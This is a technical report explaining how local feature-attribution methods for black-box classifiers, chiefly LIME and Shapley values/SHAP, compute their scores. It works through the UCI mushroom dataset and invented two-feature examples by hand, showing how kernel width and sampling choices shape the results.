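# Local explanations of complex classifiers: how feature scores are made, with the mushroom example

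## The mushroom records, the classifier and what a local explanation returns

A local explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave its output for one input. A bank may want to know why a model turned down an applicant, or a doctor why it put a patient in a high-risk group. Most methods produce a list that gives each feature of the input a score, a signed number for how far the feature pushed the prediction up or down. These methods belong to a field called explainable AI, and people use them mainly on black-box models, whose outputs anyone can obtain for any input but whose inner workings nobody can usefully read. Researchers largely agree on the form of the list but disagree about what the scores should mean, and two well-regarded methods can give the same feature of the same input quite different scores.

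A common example is a table of mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous. The table is small and its features have everyday names, so a reader can judge an explanation without special training.

### The records

The *Mushroom* table (1987) comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public data collection at the University of California, Irvine. Each of its 8,124 rows describes one mushroom, and 22 of its columns hold features such as cap shape, odour, gill size and habitat. All the features are categorical, meaning that each one's value for a given mushroom is a word from a fixed list. Odour has nine possible values: almond, anise, creosote, fishy, foul, musty, none, pungent and spicy. One more column gives the class, edible or poisonous. The original documentation, *Mushroom Database* (1987), lists 4,208 edible and 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, so a model that called everything edible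 would be right 51.8% of the time.

The mushroom records describe hypothetical samples, not collected specimens, of 23 species of gilled mushrooms from the Agaricus and Lepiota family. They are based on descriptions in a 1981 Audubon Society field guide. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, report 353 rows per species and note that the method for turning the descriptions into rows was never published. The table also labels as poisonous the species of unknown edibility, which the guide does not recommend eating. A model trained on it therefore learns to predict something closer to whether the guide recommends eating a mushroom than whether the mushroom is poisonous.

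A spore print is the powdery pattern left by spores that fall from a mushroom's cap when it is cut off and laid gills down overnight. The colour of the powder helps to identify the species, according to EncycloReader, an online copy of Wikipedia. The table allows nine spore print colours, including black, brown, chocolate, green and white.

In *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks*, Duch wrongly introduces the rows as real data, but he usefully writes several of them out in words. One is an edible mushroom from a meadow, with a bell-shaped cap, an almond odour, broad gills and a club-shaped stalk root. Another is a poisonous mushroom from an urban site, with a convex cap, a pungent odour, narrow gills and a stalk root of equal width. The two rows have the same values for the other 17 features, including the white cap and the black spore print. If a model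 classifies both correctly, at least one of the five differences must have changed its output, but the class labels don't show which.

Wagner and his co-authors criticise this table. Odour alone correlates with the class at 0.91, and a simple linear boundary separates the classes. They call the data "neither representative nor a good teaching example" and built a set of 61,069 records to replace it. Their criticism is fair when it comes to training classifiers, but an easy table has an advantage for studying explanations, because a strange explanation is easier to notice when people already know what separates the classes.

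### The classifier

A classifier here is a function f that takes the features x of one mushroom and returns a probability f(x) that the mushroom is poisonous. If f(x) is above a threshold, usually 0.5, the mushroom is classified as poisonous.

Most models need numbers as input, so a categorical feature such as odour has to be encoded. Coding the nine odours as 1 to 9 would be a mistake, because a model could then treat musty as halfway between foul and none. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own 0/1 column. A foul mushroom gets a 1 in the column "odour = foul" and a 0 in the other eight odour columns. This matters for explanations because changing the columns one at a time can easily produce a mushroom with two odours, or with a 0 in all nine columns, including "odour = none", and the model will still return a probability for that impossible input.

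Two kinds of classifier are often used with this table. One is the random forest, which consists of decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about the columns, such as whether "odour = foul" is 1. The answers lead to an end point that holds the share of poisonous mushrooms among the training records that reached it, and the forest averages these shares over all its trees. A person can easily read one tree, but with 500 trees and, say, five questions on the way down each, a single prediction depends on 2,500 answers. Many of these answers are near-repeats, and some push the prediction in opposite directions. A person could inspect every step and still be unable to tell how much the odour mattered.

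A neural network is worse in this respect. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) trained one on 4,784 of the mushroom records. It had 128 input units, fed by one-hot columns, and two hidden layers, and it classified about 99% of the held-out records correctly. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curve, and the next layer does the same with the results. The weight on "odour = foul" in the first layer has no fixed meaning, because its effect on the output depends on everything that comes after. Long before today's explanation methods existed, Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) complained in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* that such models reach high accuracy with a large number of numerical parameters, in a way that people cannot comprehend.

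### What comes back for one mushroom

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) formally defines the usual output for an input with m features as a vector e = (e₁, e₂, …, eₘ), where eᵢ is the importance of feature i for the black-box model's decision about that input. In the survey's example, an application is refused, and the importance scores are age = 0.8, income = 0.0 and education = −0.2. Age pushed towards refusal, education pushed a little against it, and income had no importance.

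For a mushroom, the list might be: odour = foul, +0.25; spore print = chocolate, +0.12; gill size = broad, −0.06. (These numbers are made up to show the form.) Each entry pairs a feature with its value, so the first score is for this mushroom's foul odour and doesn't show what effect an almond odour would have had. The sign depends on which class is being explained. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) documents charts for a mushroom classifier in which positive values mean a higher probability that the mushroom is poisonous and negative values mean a lower one. This report uses the same convention from here on. Some methods first divide measurements into ranges; the study's charts, for example, had entries such as a stalk height above 7.74 cm.

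A global explanation describes which features matter in a model across a whole population of inputs. For a linear model, it can be the table of weights. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) gives such a table for the one-hot mushroom columns, with weights of 0.79 for a foul odour, 0.75 for narrow gills, 0.53 for a chocolate spore print and 0.33 for a green one. These weights are the same for every mushroom, even one with neither a foul odour nor narrow gills.

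Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, make the relation between local and global exact for features that are either 0 or 1. Their local score for a feature X is the change in the probability of class 1 when X goes from 0 to 1 and the other relevant features stay at fixed values r:

P(y = 1 | X = 1, r) − P(y = 1 | X = 0, r)

Their global score is the average of this difference over all settings r, weighted by how often each occurs. A feature worth +0.5 in half of the settings and −0.5 in the other half can therefore get a global score of zero, even though it affects every prediction.

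In Li's explanation of a random forest's prediction for one case in the mushroom table, the five features with the highest local scores ranked 3rd, 2nd, 10th, 4th and 9th globally, so the top global feature was not among them. LIME, a rival method that fits a small linear model around the case, gave a strong score to the mushroom not being odourless, and this score counted against the class the forest had predicted. Li's method did not include that condition in its top five. One example cannot show how often such differences occur, but it shows that a global ranking cannot replace a local list and that two methods can give different local lists for the same prediction.

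Ibrahim's group computed local scores for 1,000 mushrooms and sorted the mushrooms into groups with similar score lists. With DeepLIFT, a method that traces the difference in output between an input and a neutral reference, spore-print colour ranked first for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest. A single ranking for the whole network would therefore have put the wrong feature first for at least 46% of them. The group dropped the signs of the scores before comparing the lists, so the results show how strongly each feature counted but not in which direction.

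### Four rules to check against

Simple rules can tell the edible mushrooms from the poisonous ones in the 8,124 records, although the field guide warns that no simple rule can do this. In 1997 Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist in Toruń, Poland, sent the dataset's maintainers four rules that his group had extracted with the help of neural networks, and the documentation has included them since. Each rule identifies poisonous mushrooms that the earlier ones missed.

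| A mushroom is poisonous if | Poisonous mushrooms still missed | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| its odour is anything but almond, anise or none | 120 | 98.52% |
| or its spore print is green | 48 | 99.41% |
| or it has no odour, a scaly stalk surface below the ring, and a stalk colour above the ring other than brown | 8 | 99.90% |
| or it grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 | 100% |

The rules use six of the 22 features and never classify an edible mushroom as poisonous. The green spore print in the second rule probably comes from a real species, *Chlorophyllum molybdites*. Mushroom Appreciation's *poisonous mushrooms* lists this species, which makes people very sick and which some call the "green spored Lepiota" after its print. A global ranking can miss how much a feature matters for particular mushrooms. In the linear model above, eleven columns have a larger positive weight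 than green spores, but a green print alone is enough to identify 72 of the 120 poisonous mushrooms with a harmless odour.

The rules are therefore a useful check on explanation methods. In these records, every mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. If a method explains an accurate model's classification of such a mushroom and gives the odour a score of zero, or a score towards edible, the method may well be faulty.

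An explanation that differs from the rules may still be right, because the rules describe the records and an explanation is supposed to describe the model. Duch and his co-authors wrote in 2004 that finding understandable rules in data is a different task from building a model that predicts. Many combinations of features can produce the same classifications here. The documentation mentions slightly more complex rule sets that use gill size, gill spacing or the stalk surface above the ring, and Wagner's team found that about half of the features correlate with the class at between 0.25 and 0.5. A forest with perfect test accuracy can still classify a mushroom as poisonous after someone changes its odour from foul to none, presumably because enough other features still indicate that it is poisonous. The rules also don't cover mushrooms that are not in the table. Two models can give the same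 answers for all 8,124 records but different answers for a foul-smelling mushroom that looks edible in every other respect, and several explanation methods work by feeding the model such artificial inputs.

### A model small enough to work by hand

With 22 features, no one can check a score by hand, so the two-feature example has an invented model that uses only odour and spore print, and an invented population of 100 mushrooms. The counts and probabilities do not come from the UCI table.

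| Odour | Spore print | Mushrooms | Model's probability of poisonous | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| foul | chocolate | 36 | 1.00 | poisonous |
| foul | brown | 4 | 0.90 | poisonous |
| none | chocolate | 4 | 0.60 | poisonous |
| none | brown | 56 | 0.10 | edible |

The model classifies a mushroom as poisonous if its predicted probability of being poisonous is at least 0.50. The example explained here is a foul-smelling mushroom with a chocolate spore print, for which the model predicts a probability of 1.00.

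The numbers are deliberately awkward. Odour and spore print nearly always go together, since 92 of the 100 mushrooms are either foul with chocolate spores or odourless with brown ones. Their effects also don't simply add. Chocolate spores instead of brown raise the probability by 0.50 in an odourless mushroom but only by 0.10 in a foul one, where the odour has already made it high. So there is no obvious way to split the credit for the 1.00 between the two features, or to decide how much the eight unusual mushrooms should count.

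The meaning of the score for "odour = foul" on this mushroom depends on the method. In LIME, it is the coefficient of foul odour in a local linear model, a weighted sum fitted to imitate the black-box model around this one case. In SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value from game theory, it is the odour's share of the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction over the population. For neural networks, there are gradient methods that add up the output's sensitivity to the odour columns along a path from a neutral reference input to this mushroom. Other researchers prefer to replace the score with a rule, a set of feature values that fixes the model's prediction, or almost always does, whatever the remaining features are.

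## Scores as the weights of a local linear model (LIME)

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses the weights of a local linear model as its scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for people who have to decide whether to act on a prediction.

Accuracy alone doesn't settle that question, as one of their classifiers showed. It sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. When LIME explained one of its predictions, the words with high weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and presumably had the same pattern, so the classifier could do well on them and still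 fail on posts from elsewhere.

Models that people can read avoid this problem, but they may be less accurate. Ribeiro and his co-authors argue that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input, much as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. A simple model then only has to match the black-box model there, a property they call local fidelity, and it can be badly wrong elsewhere. Two mushrooms can therefore get different scores for the same foul odour, which would be impossible with a single linear model for the whole table. The method needs only the black-box model's outputs, so it works the same way for a random forest and a neural network.

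### What LIME minimises

Let f be the black-box model and x the mushroom whose prediction needs explaining. The local linear model g does not use the mushroom's features in their original form. It uses a list z′ of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every feature that still has the value it has in x and a 0 for every feature that has changed. For x itself, the list is all ones. LIME looks for the g that minimises

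L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed samples z, and each squared error counts in proportion to the sample's closeness to x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to x has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, so g's errors on distant samples add little to the loss. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly.

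The second term, Ω(g), is a penalty on complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and his co-authors set it to zero if g uses at most K features and to infinity if g uses more. The user chooses K. The limit is needed because a list of hundreds of weights would be no easier to understand than the original model. Finding the best K features would take too long, so they choose features with the lasso, a type of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They then refit the weights of the chosen features by ordinary least squares.

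### The procedure for a table

The software library that the researchers published with the paper has a version for tabular data. According to LIME's documentation and a copy of the code on uithub, this version explains a prediction about a mushroom as follows.

1. It counts how often each value of each feature occurs in the training records.
2. It makes 5,000 samples by default. The first is the mushroom itself. For each of the others, it draws a value for every feature from the training frequencies, without regard to the values it has drawn for the other features.
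3. It recodes each sample as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for "same as in this mushroom" and 0 for "changed".
4. It gives the samples, in their original form, to the black-box model and records the predicted probabilities.
5. It weights each sample by its distance from the mushroom. With zeros and ones, the usual Euclidean distance is the square root of the number of changed features.
6. It selects the features for the explanation. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds one feature at a time, always the one that improves the weighted fit most. If the user asks for more, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.
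7. It fits a weighted linear regression on the selected features. The coefficients are the scores.

The third step throws away a lot of information. The table has nine odours, but the local linear model can only distinguish foul from not foul. An almond-smelling sample and a pungent one both have a 0 in the odour column, even though the black-box model may give them quite different probabilities. The score for "odour = foul" therefore compares foul with a mixture of the eight other odours, in which common odours count for more.

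The second step can also draw the original value again. In the library's mushroom tutorial, 26.3% of the training mushrooms have a foul odour, so about 1,300 of the 5,000 samples for a foul-smelling mushroom will still have a foul odour.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the black-box model takes to make 5,000 predictions. In 2016, Ribeiro's team took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image classifier.

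### The foul odour of mushroom 137

The mushroom tutorial is a notebook of code and results, with a copy on nbviewer. It trains a forest of 500 trees on 80% of the UCI records, and the forest classifies every mushroom in the remaining 20% correctly. The notebook then uses LIME, with a kernel width of 3, to find the five most important features of test mushroom 137. This mushroom has a foul odour, and the forest gives a probability of 1.0 that it is poisonous.

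The forest needs one-hot columns, but LIME receives odour as a single column of codes, so that every sample it makes has exactly one odour. A short function in the notebook converts LIME's samples to one-hot columns and passes them to the forest. The numerical values of the codes do not affect the local linear model, which only uses whether a sample's code differs from that of the mushroom being explained.

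To check LIME's score for odour, the notebook replaces foul with each of the other odours in turn and leaves the other 21 features unchanged.

| Odour in place of foul | Share of the non-foul training records | Forest's probability of poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.1% | 0.70 |
| almond | 6.9% | 0.86 |
| anise | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| musty | 0.5% | 0.88 |
| spicy | 9.8% | 0.88 |
| creosote | 3.1% | 0.89 |
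| fishy | 9.6% | 0.89 |
| pungent | 4.3% | 0.89 |

The average of these probabilities, weighted by the shares, is 0.77. Losing the foul odour thus lowers the probability by 0.23 on average. The notebook's text gives LIME's weight as 0.24 in one place and 0.26 in another, presumably because LIME draws new random samples each time the code is run. Both numbers are close to 0.23, and the notebook concludes that the linear model did well.

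With no odour at all, the forest still gives the mushroom a probability of 0.70 of being poisonous, well above the threshold of 0.5, and none of the eight replacements changes the verdict. The other features are enough for it. The score "odour = foul, +0.24" does not measure whether the odour is necessary for the verdict, though someone who reads it at the top of the list might reasonably think that the forest would have called the mushroom edible without the foul smell.

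The score also depends on the mushrooms in the table. Odourless mushrooms make up 59% of the non-foul records and account for most of the drop. A plain average of the eight probabilities would be 0.86, a drop of only 0.14. LIME could therefore give the same mushroom a noticeably lower odour score, for the same forest, if it took its frequencies from a table with few odourless mushrooms.

Duch's first rule treats almond and anise as harmless odours, but the table also shows that replacing foul with almond lowers the probability only slightly more than replacing it with fishy does. For this mushroom, the forest's prediction seems to depend mostly on whether the odour is foul and whether it is "none", a pattern that a single score averaged over eight odours can't show.

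Another difference between the check and the score is that the check changes only the odour, while LIME's samples differ from the mushroom in many features at once, as described in the notebook. The two numbers agree if the odour has much the same effect whatever the other features are. Features behave this way in the notebook's first example, a forest that classifies iris flowers. Increasing one flower's petal width lowers the forest's probability for the species setosa from 1.0 to 0.48, increasing the petal length lowers it to 0.55, and increasing both lowers it to 0.03. The separate drops, 0.52 and 0.45, add up to the joint drop of 0.97, so a linear model describes this behaviour well.

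### The two-feature example by hand

In the two-feature example the effects are not additive, so the agreement disappears. The mushroom being explained is foul and has a chocolate spore print, and the model gives it a probability of 1.00. In the invented population, 40 of the 100 mushrooms are foul and 40 have chocolate spores. LIME draws the two features separately, so 16% of its samples are foul with chocolate spores, 24% foul with brown, 24% odourless with chocolate and 36% odourless with brown. The two mixed combinations (foul with brown and odourless with chocolate) make up 8% of the population but 48% of the samples. This side effect of separate draws matters for other methods too.

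Suppose first that all samples have equal weight. Because the draws are separate, the regression coefficient for the odour is simply the average probability of the samples that keep the foul odour minus the average probability of those that lose it:

0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.94 (foul)

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30 (not foul)

The score for the odour is 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64. The same calculation for the spore print gives 0.76 − 0.42 = 0.34. The average over all the samples is 0.556, and each feature keeps its value in 40% of them, so the intercept is 0.556 − 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.164.

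The linear model's prediction for this mushroom is the intercept plus both scores, 0.164 + 0.64 + 0.34 = 1.144. A probability can't exceed 1, but a linear regression's output can, and here the regression adds two effects that overlap. The library returns a measure of fit, R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. Here R² is 0.93, so a user who looked only at R² would see no problem. The library has an option to print the intercept and the linear model's prediction, but the mushroom notebook leaves it off.

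Now suppose that each changed feature halves a sample's weight. The samples that keep the chocolate spores then make up 57% of the total weight instead of 40%. The odour's real effect is 0.40 in mushrooms with chocolate spores and 0.80 in mushrooms with brown ones, and LIME's score is a weighted average of the two:

0.57 × 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.80 = 0.57

As the neighbourhood shrinks further, samples with both features changed lose nearly all their influence, and the score approaches 0.40, the effect of changing the odour alone.

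| Weight that a sample keeps for each change | Odour score | Spore print score | Linear model's prediction for this mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 0.64 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| half | 0.57 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| almost none | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

All three rows use the same black-box model, mushroom and population. Only the weighting differs, and it changes the spore print's score from about half the odour's score to a quarter of it.

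According to the library's README, users should read the scores as amounts to subtract from the predicted probability, including when they remove two words from a text at once, so the last row isn't necessarily the correct one. Subtracting the scores in the two-feature example gives mixed results.

| Change to the mushroom | Model's real probability | Prediction from equal-weight scores | Prediction from single-change scores |
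|---|---|---|---|
| odour becomes none | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| spore print becomes brown | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| both | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The single-change scores are exactly right when one feature changes but badly wrong when two change together, putting a clearly edible mushroom at the threshold of 0.50. The equal-weight scores are nearly right for two changes but wrong for one. Because LIME gives each feature only one number, it can't get all three cases right, so the best kernel width depends on which changes the user wants to know about.

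### Kernel width and the word "local"

The width of 3 in the notebook sounds small, but whether it is depends on the formula in the code. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants, give the weight in the standard implementation as exp(−D²/σ²), the same as in the original paper. The code is different. The lines of the tabular version in Snyk's *How to use lime* take the square root of that expression, which gives

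weight = exp(−k / 2σ²)

for a sample with k changed features. A sample with 12 of its 22 features changed therefore keeps a weight of exp(−12/18), or 0.51, at a width of 3. Under the paper's formula it would keep only 0.26. Even a sample that shares no feature value with mushroom 137 keeps a weight of 0.29.

If the user doesn't set a width, the library uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which is about 3.5 for 22 features. At this even wider setting, a sample with 12 changed features has a weight of 0.62. Because the default width grows with the number of features, a sample in which every feature has changed has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are.

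These weights hardly concentrate the samples around the mushroom. At width 3, each change reduces a sample's weight by only about 5%. Foul mushrooms are 26.3% of the training records, and after weighting they make up about 27.4% of the total sample weight for mushroom 137. The shares of the mushroom's other feature values rise by similarly small amounts. The linear model therefore approximates the forest over nearly the whole range of mushrooms that the value frequencies can produce, and "local" mostly means that LIME recodes the features relative to this mushroom's values.

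In the two-feature example with equal weights, a chocolate spore print gets a score of 0.34 for both the foul mushroom and an odourless mushroom, although its real effect on the model's probability is five times as large for the odourless one. With a wide kernel, all mushrooms that share a feature value get nearly the same score for it. This is useful information about the model, but LIME was meant to show what happens near one input, where the effect may be different.

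A narrower kernel has its own problems. The R package localModel offers a function, *gaussian_kernel*, that sets the width in the original formula to 1, so a sample with k changes has a weight of exp(−k). One change gives a weight of 0.37, and 12 changes give 0.000006. If all 5,000 samples had 12 changes, their combined weight would be only 0.03, against 1 for the original mushroom. Few of the samples that LIME draws from the training frequencies would have any influence, and the scores would depend heavily on the handful that happened to be close to the mushroom. The library's regression also includes a small penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The penalty makes no noticeable difference when thousands of samples have substantial weight, but it can dominate when almost none do.

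When a table has both categories and measurements, the user must also choose how much a change of category counts relative to a difference in a number. SLDS LMU's *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* describes distance measures with a separate setting for this, and warns that a suitable distance for mixed data can be hard to find. If the mushroom table included stalk heights, the user would have to decide how many centimetres of height difference count as much as a change of odour.

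### What the mathematics of tabular LIME shows

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the library's scores converge to as the number of samples grows, for numerical features only. LIME first splits the range of each numerical feature into bins, by default four with about equal numbers of training records. For each sample, it then draws a random bin for each feature and a value within that bin. The feature's 0/1 column records whether the sample's value is in the same bin as the input's.

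They prove that, with enough samples and no penalty in the regression, the scores settle close to fixed values, and they give a formula for these values. For feature j it simplifies to

βⱼ = (weighted average of f over samples that keep feature j) − (weighted average of f over samples that change it)

This is the calculation from the two-feature example, with the kernel weights included in the averages. The same algebra works for categories, because LIME also draws those separately. With a very wide kernel, the weights in the formula all become 1, and the score depends on the input only through the bin of feature j.

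It follows that if the black-box model is linear, the scores are proportional to its coefficients, and if the model ignores a feature, that feature's score is zero apart from sampling noise. The scores for a sum of two models are also the sums of the two models' scores, so a forest's scores are the averages of its trees' scores. Garreau and von Luxburg reasonably defend such basic checks by asking why anyone should trust a method on a deep network if it fails on a model that people can already explain.

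The converse of the second property does not hold, since a feature with a score of zero may still matter. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, found that important features can disappear from an explanation when the user changes one setting. The newer work finds that opposite effects can also cancel to a score of zero at certain kernel widths under the default weights. Suppose that a third feature raises the probability of poisonous by 0.20 in mushrooms with chocolate spores and lowers it by 0.30 in mushrooms with brown ones, and that 40% of the samples have chocolate spores. For a mushroom with chocolate spores, the equal-weight score of this feature is 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.30 = −0.10. With a very narrow kernel, the score is +0.20. At some width in between, the samples with chocolate spores carry 60% of the weight, and the score is exactly zero.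 The feature affects the model's output for every mushroom, but a user with that kernel width would conclude that it has no effect, and a user with a wider one would get the direction wrong for this mushroom.

All inputs in the same bins have the same scores in the limit, and the scores can change completely when a value crosses a bin boundary. If one boundary for stalk height is at 7.74 cm, mushrooms with stalks of 7.7 and 7.8 cm may get very different explanations, even if the model treats them almost identically. For decision trees, which also divide the inputs into boxes, Garreau and von Luxburg report artefacts in LIME's scores that may mislead users.

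Their theorem is a poor guide to how many samples a user needs. The number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of features. For 22 features with four bins each and a model that returns probabilities, it comes to more than 10¹⁹ samples, while the library draws 5,000. Proofs of this kind often require far more samples than are needed in practice, and in their experiments the results of repeated runs with 5,000 samples scattered around the predicted values. They advise drawing as many samples as possible.

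They also give the default kernel width as √(0.75 × number of features), while the code uses 0.75 × √(number of features). For 22 features, their formula gives 4.1 and the code gives 3.5. The theorem allows any positive width, so the mistake doesn't affect the results.

### Attempts to repair it

LIME has remained popular despite these problems, and by January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited the original work. Many of these papers propose changes to LIME. In a survey, Knab and colleagues sort the variants by the part of the procedure they change (the features, the samples, the fitted model or the presentation) and by which of five problems they are meant to solve. The five problems are samples that don't represent the input's surroundings, a linear model that doesn't match the black-box model, explanations that are hard to read, scores that vary between runs or between similar inputs,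 and long computing times.

The first two are easy to confuse. In the two-feature example, a narrower kernel lowers the odour score from 0.64 to 0.40 and so makes it more local. But no kernel makes a linear model match all four probabilities, because the effects of odour and spore print overlap. The survey notes that a poor match can come from bad samples or from a fitted model that is too simple. A variant that only improves the sampling will not fix a model that is too simple.

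Some changes are already available as options or in other packages. For numerical features, the library can centre its samples on the input instead of on the average of the training data. It always draws categories from the training frequencies, so this option would do nothing for the mushroom table. The R package localModel chooses its bins separately for each input, and another R package, iml, doesn't use bins. Garreau and von Luxburg mention a result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME's scores without bins are close to those of gradient-based methods. The library's list of wanted improvements has included better sampling for tables, perhaps with draws that take the other features into account.

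Knab and colleagues warn that solving one problem can worsen another. Samples closer to the input can take longer to generate, and scores that vary less may require more computing time. Most of this work still requires choosing a kernel width, which affects the scores. KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression almost unchanged but replaces the distance-based weights with fixed ones, chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

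## Scores as shares of the prediction (Shapley values and SHAP)

LIME's intercept and scores do not have to add up to the prediction, and in the two-feature example with equal weights their sum exceeded it. Another family of methods takes the gap between the prediction for this mushroom and the model's average prediction over the population, and divides all of it among the features. In the two-feature example the average is 0.476, so the scores for the foul odour and the chocolate spore print add up to 1.00 − 0.476 = 0.524.

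The average is a reasonable starting point because it is what someone would expect the model to predict if they knew only which population the mushroom came from. Using it also makes every score relative to that population. If the 40 foul mushrooms were the whole population, the foul odour would get a score of zero, because all of them have it.

Scores that must add up to the gap can't all be zero when the gap is large. Older methods could give all zeros in that case, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) pointed out in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Those methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. Suppose a model classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour or a green spore print, and this mushroom has both. Hiding either feature alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other is enough. Both features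 therefore score zero, even though they are the reason for the prediction.

Requiring the scores to add up to 0.524 is not enough to determine each score. Giving the odour all of the 0.524 meets the requirement, and so does giving each of the two features 0.262.

### Revealing the features in both orders

One way to choose a division is to start with both features hidden, reveal them one at a time, and credit each with the change in the expected prediction. This requires a rule for what the model receives in place of a hidden feature. Under marginal replacement, the hidden feature takes its values from the whole population, whatever values the known features have. With only the odour known, the expected prediction is 0.94, the same as the equal-weight average for LIME's foul samples. With only the spore print known, it is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.76.

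The expected prediction is 0.476, the average, when neither feature is known, and 1.00 when both are. The credit each feature gets depends on which one becomes known first.

| Order | Expected prediction at each step | Credit for odour | Credit for spore print |
|---|---|---|---|
| odour, then spore print | 0.476 → 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.464 | 0.060 |
| spore print, then odour | 0.476 → 0.76 → 1.00 | 0.240 | 0.284 |
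| average of the two orders | | 0.352 | 0.172 |

Each feature gets a higher score when it is added first, because either one alone already makes the mushroom look poisonous. Nothing about the mushroom makes one order more correct, so the method averages each feature's scores over both orders. The averages, 0.352 for the odour and 0.172 for the spore print, are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.524.

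Unlike LIME's equal-weight scores, Shapley values depend on the individual mushroom. A chocolate spore print has a value of 0.172 in the foul mushroom and 0.292 in an odourless one, where the model relies more on the spore print.

A waterfall chart shows the scores as horizontal bars, each starting where the previous one ended. Here the chart starts at the average prediction, 0.476. The spore print's bar runs right to 0.648, and the odour's bar runs from there to 1.00. A feature with a negative score would have a bar running left. Charts usually order the features by the size of their scores, and changing the order would move the bars without changing their lengths.

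The points between the bars are only running totals. The 0.648 in this chart, for example, is neither the model's expected prediction when only the spore print is known (0.76) nor its prediction for an odourless mushroom with chocolate spores (0.60). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) has a similar diagram in which each point is an expected prediction, but it shows a single order of revealing the features, while the scores are averages over all orders.

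### Shapley's formula and conditions

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they win together, when some players contribute more than others and a player's contribution depends on who else is playing. For explanations, the features are the players. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the expected prediction when the model knows only the features in S. The score of feature i is

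φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is the change that i makes when S is already known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always 1/2. With 22 features, the odour comes first in 1/22 of the orders, second in another 1/22, and so on, so each position counts equally.

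Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet. He used three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science call them symmetry, linearity and carrier. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the now more common list of four, which splits carrier into efficiency and dummy and keeps only the additive part of linearity.

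- Efficiency: the scores add up to the gap. For the foul mushroom, they must come to 0.524.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same change, whatever else is known, get the same score. The order of the columns in the table therefore has no effect.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the expected prediction gets zero. If no tree in a forest asks about habitat, then with marginal replacement habitat scores zero.
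- Additivity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, as they are with LIME.

Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The first three are hard to object to as rules of fair division, but additivity has more to do with convenient calculation than with fairness. The conditions also have to hold for many different games, while a user only wants to explain one prediction. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, partly answers this concern by proving that it is enough to apply the conditions to the game itself, the smaller games in which some players stay out, and the games formed by adding and subtracting these.

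### From single predictions to SHAP

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with the idea of using Shapley values to explain single predictions. In earlier work they retrained the classifier on every subset of the features, which takes a long time and explains many models instead of the one in use. Their 2010 method keeps the trained classifier and replaces hidden values with others, treating every possible value as equally likely. In the two-feature example, this changes the average to 0.65 and the scores to 0.25 for the odour and 0.10 for the spore print.

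*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this work to cover other explanation methods, and Lundberg and Lee developed the idea into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) a year later. They noticed that six methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all produce an explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ

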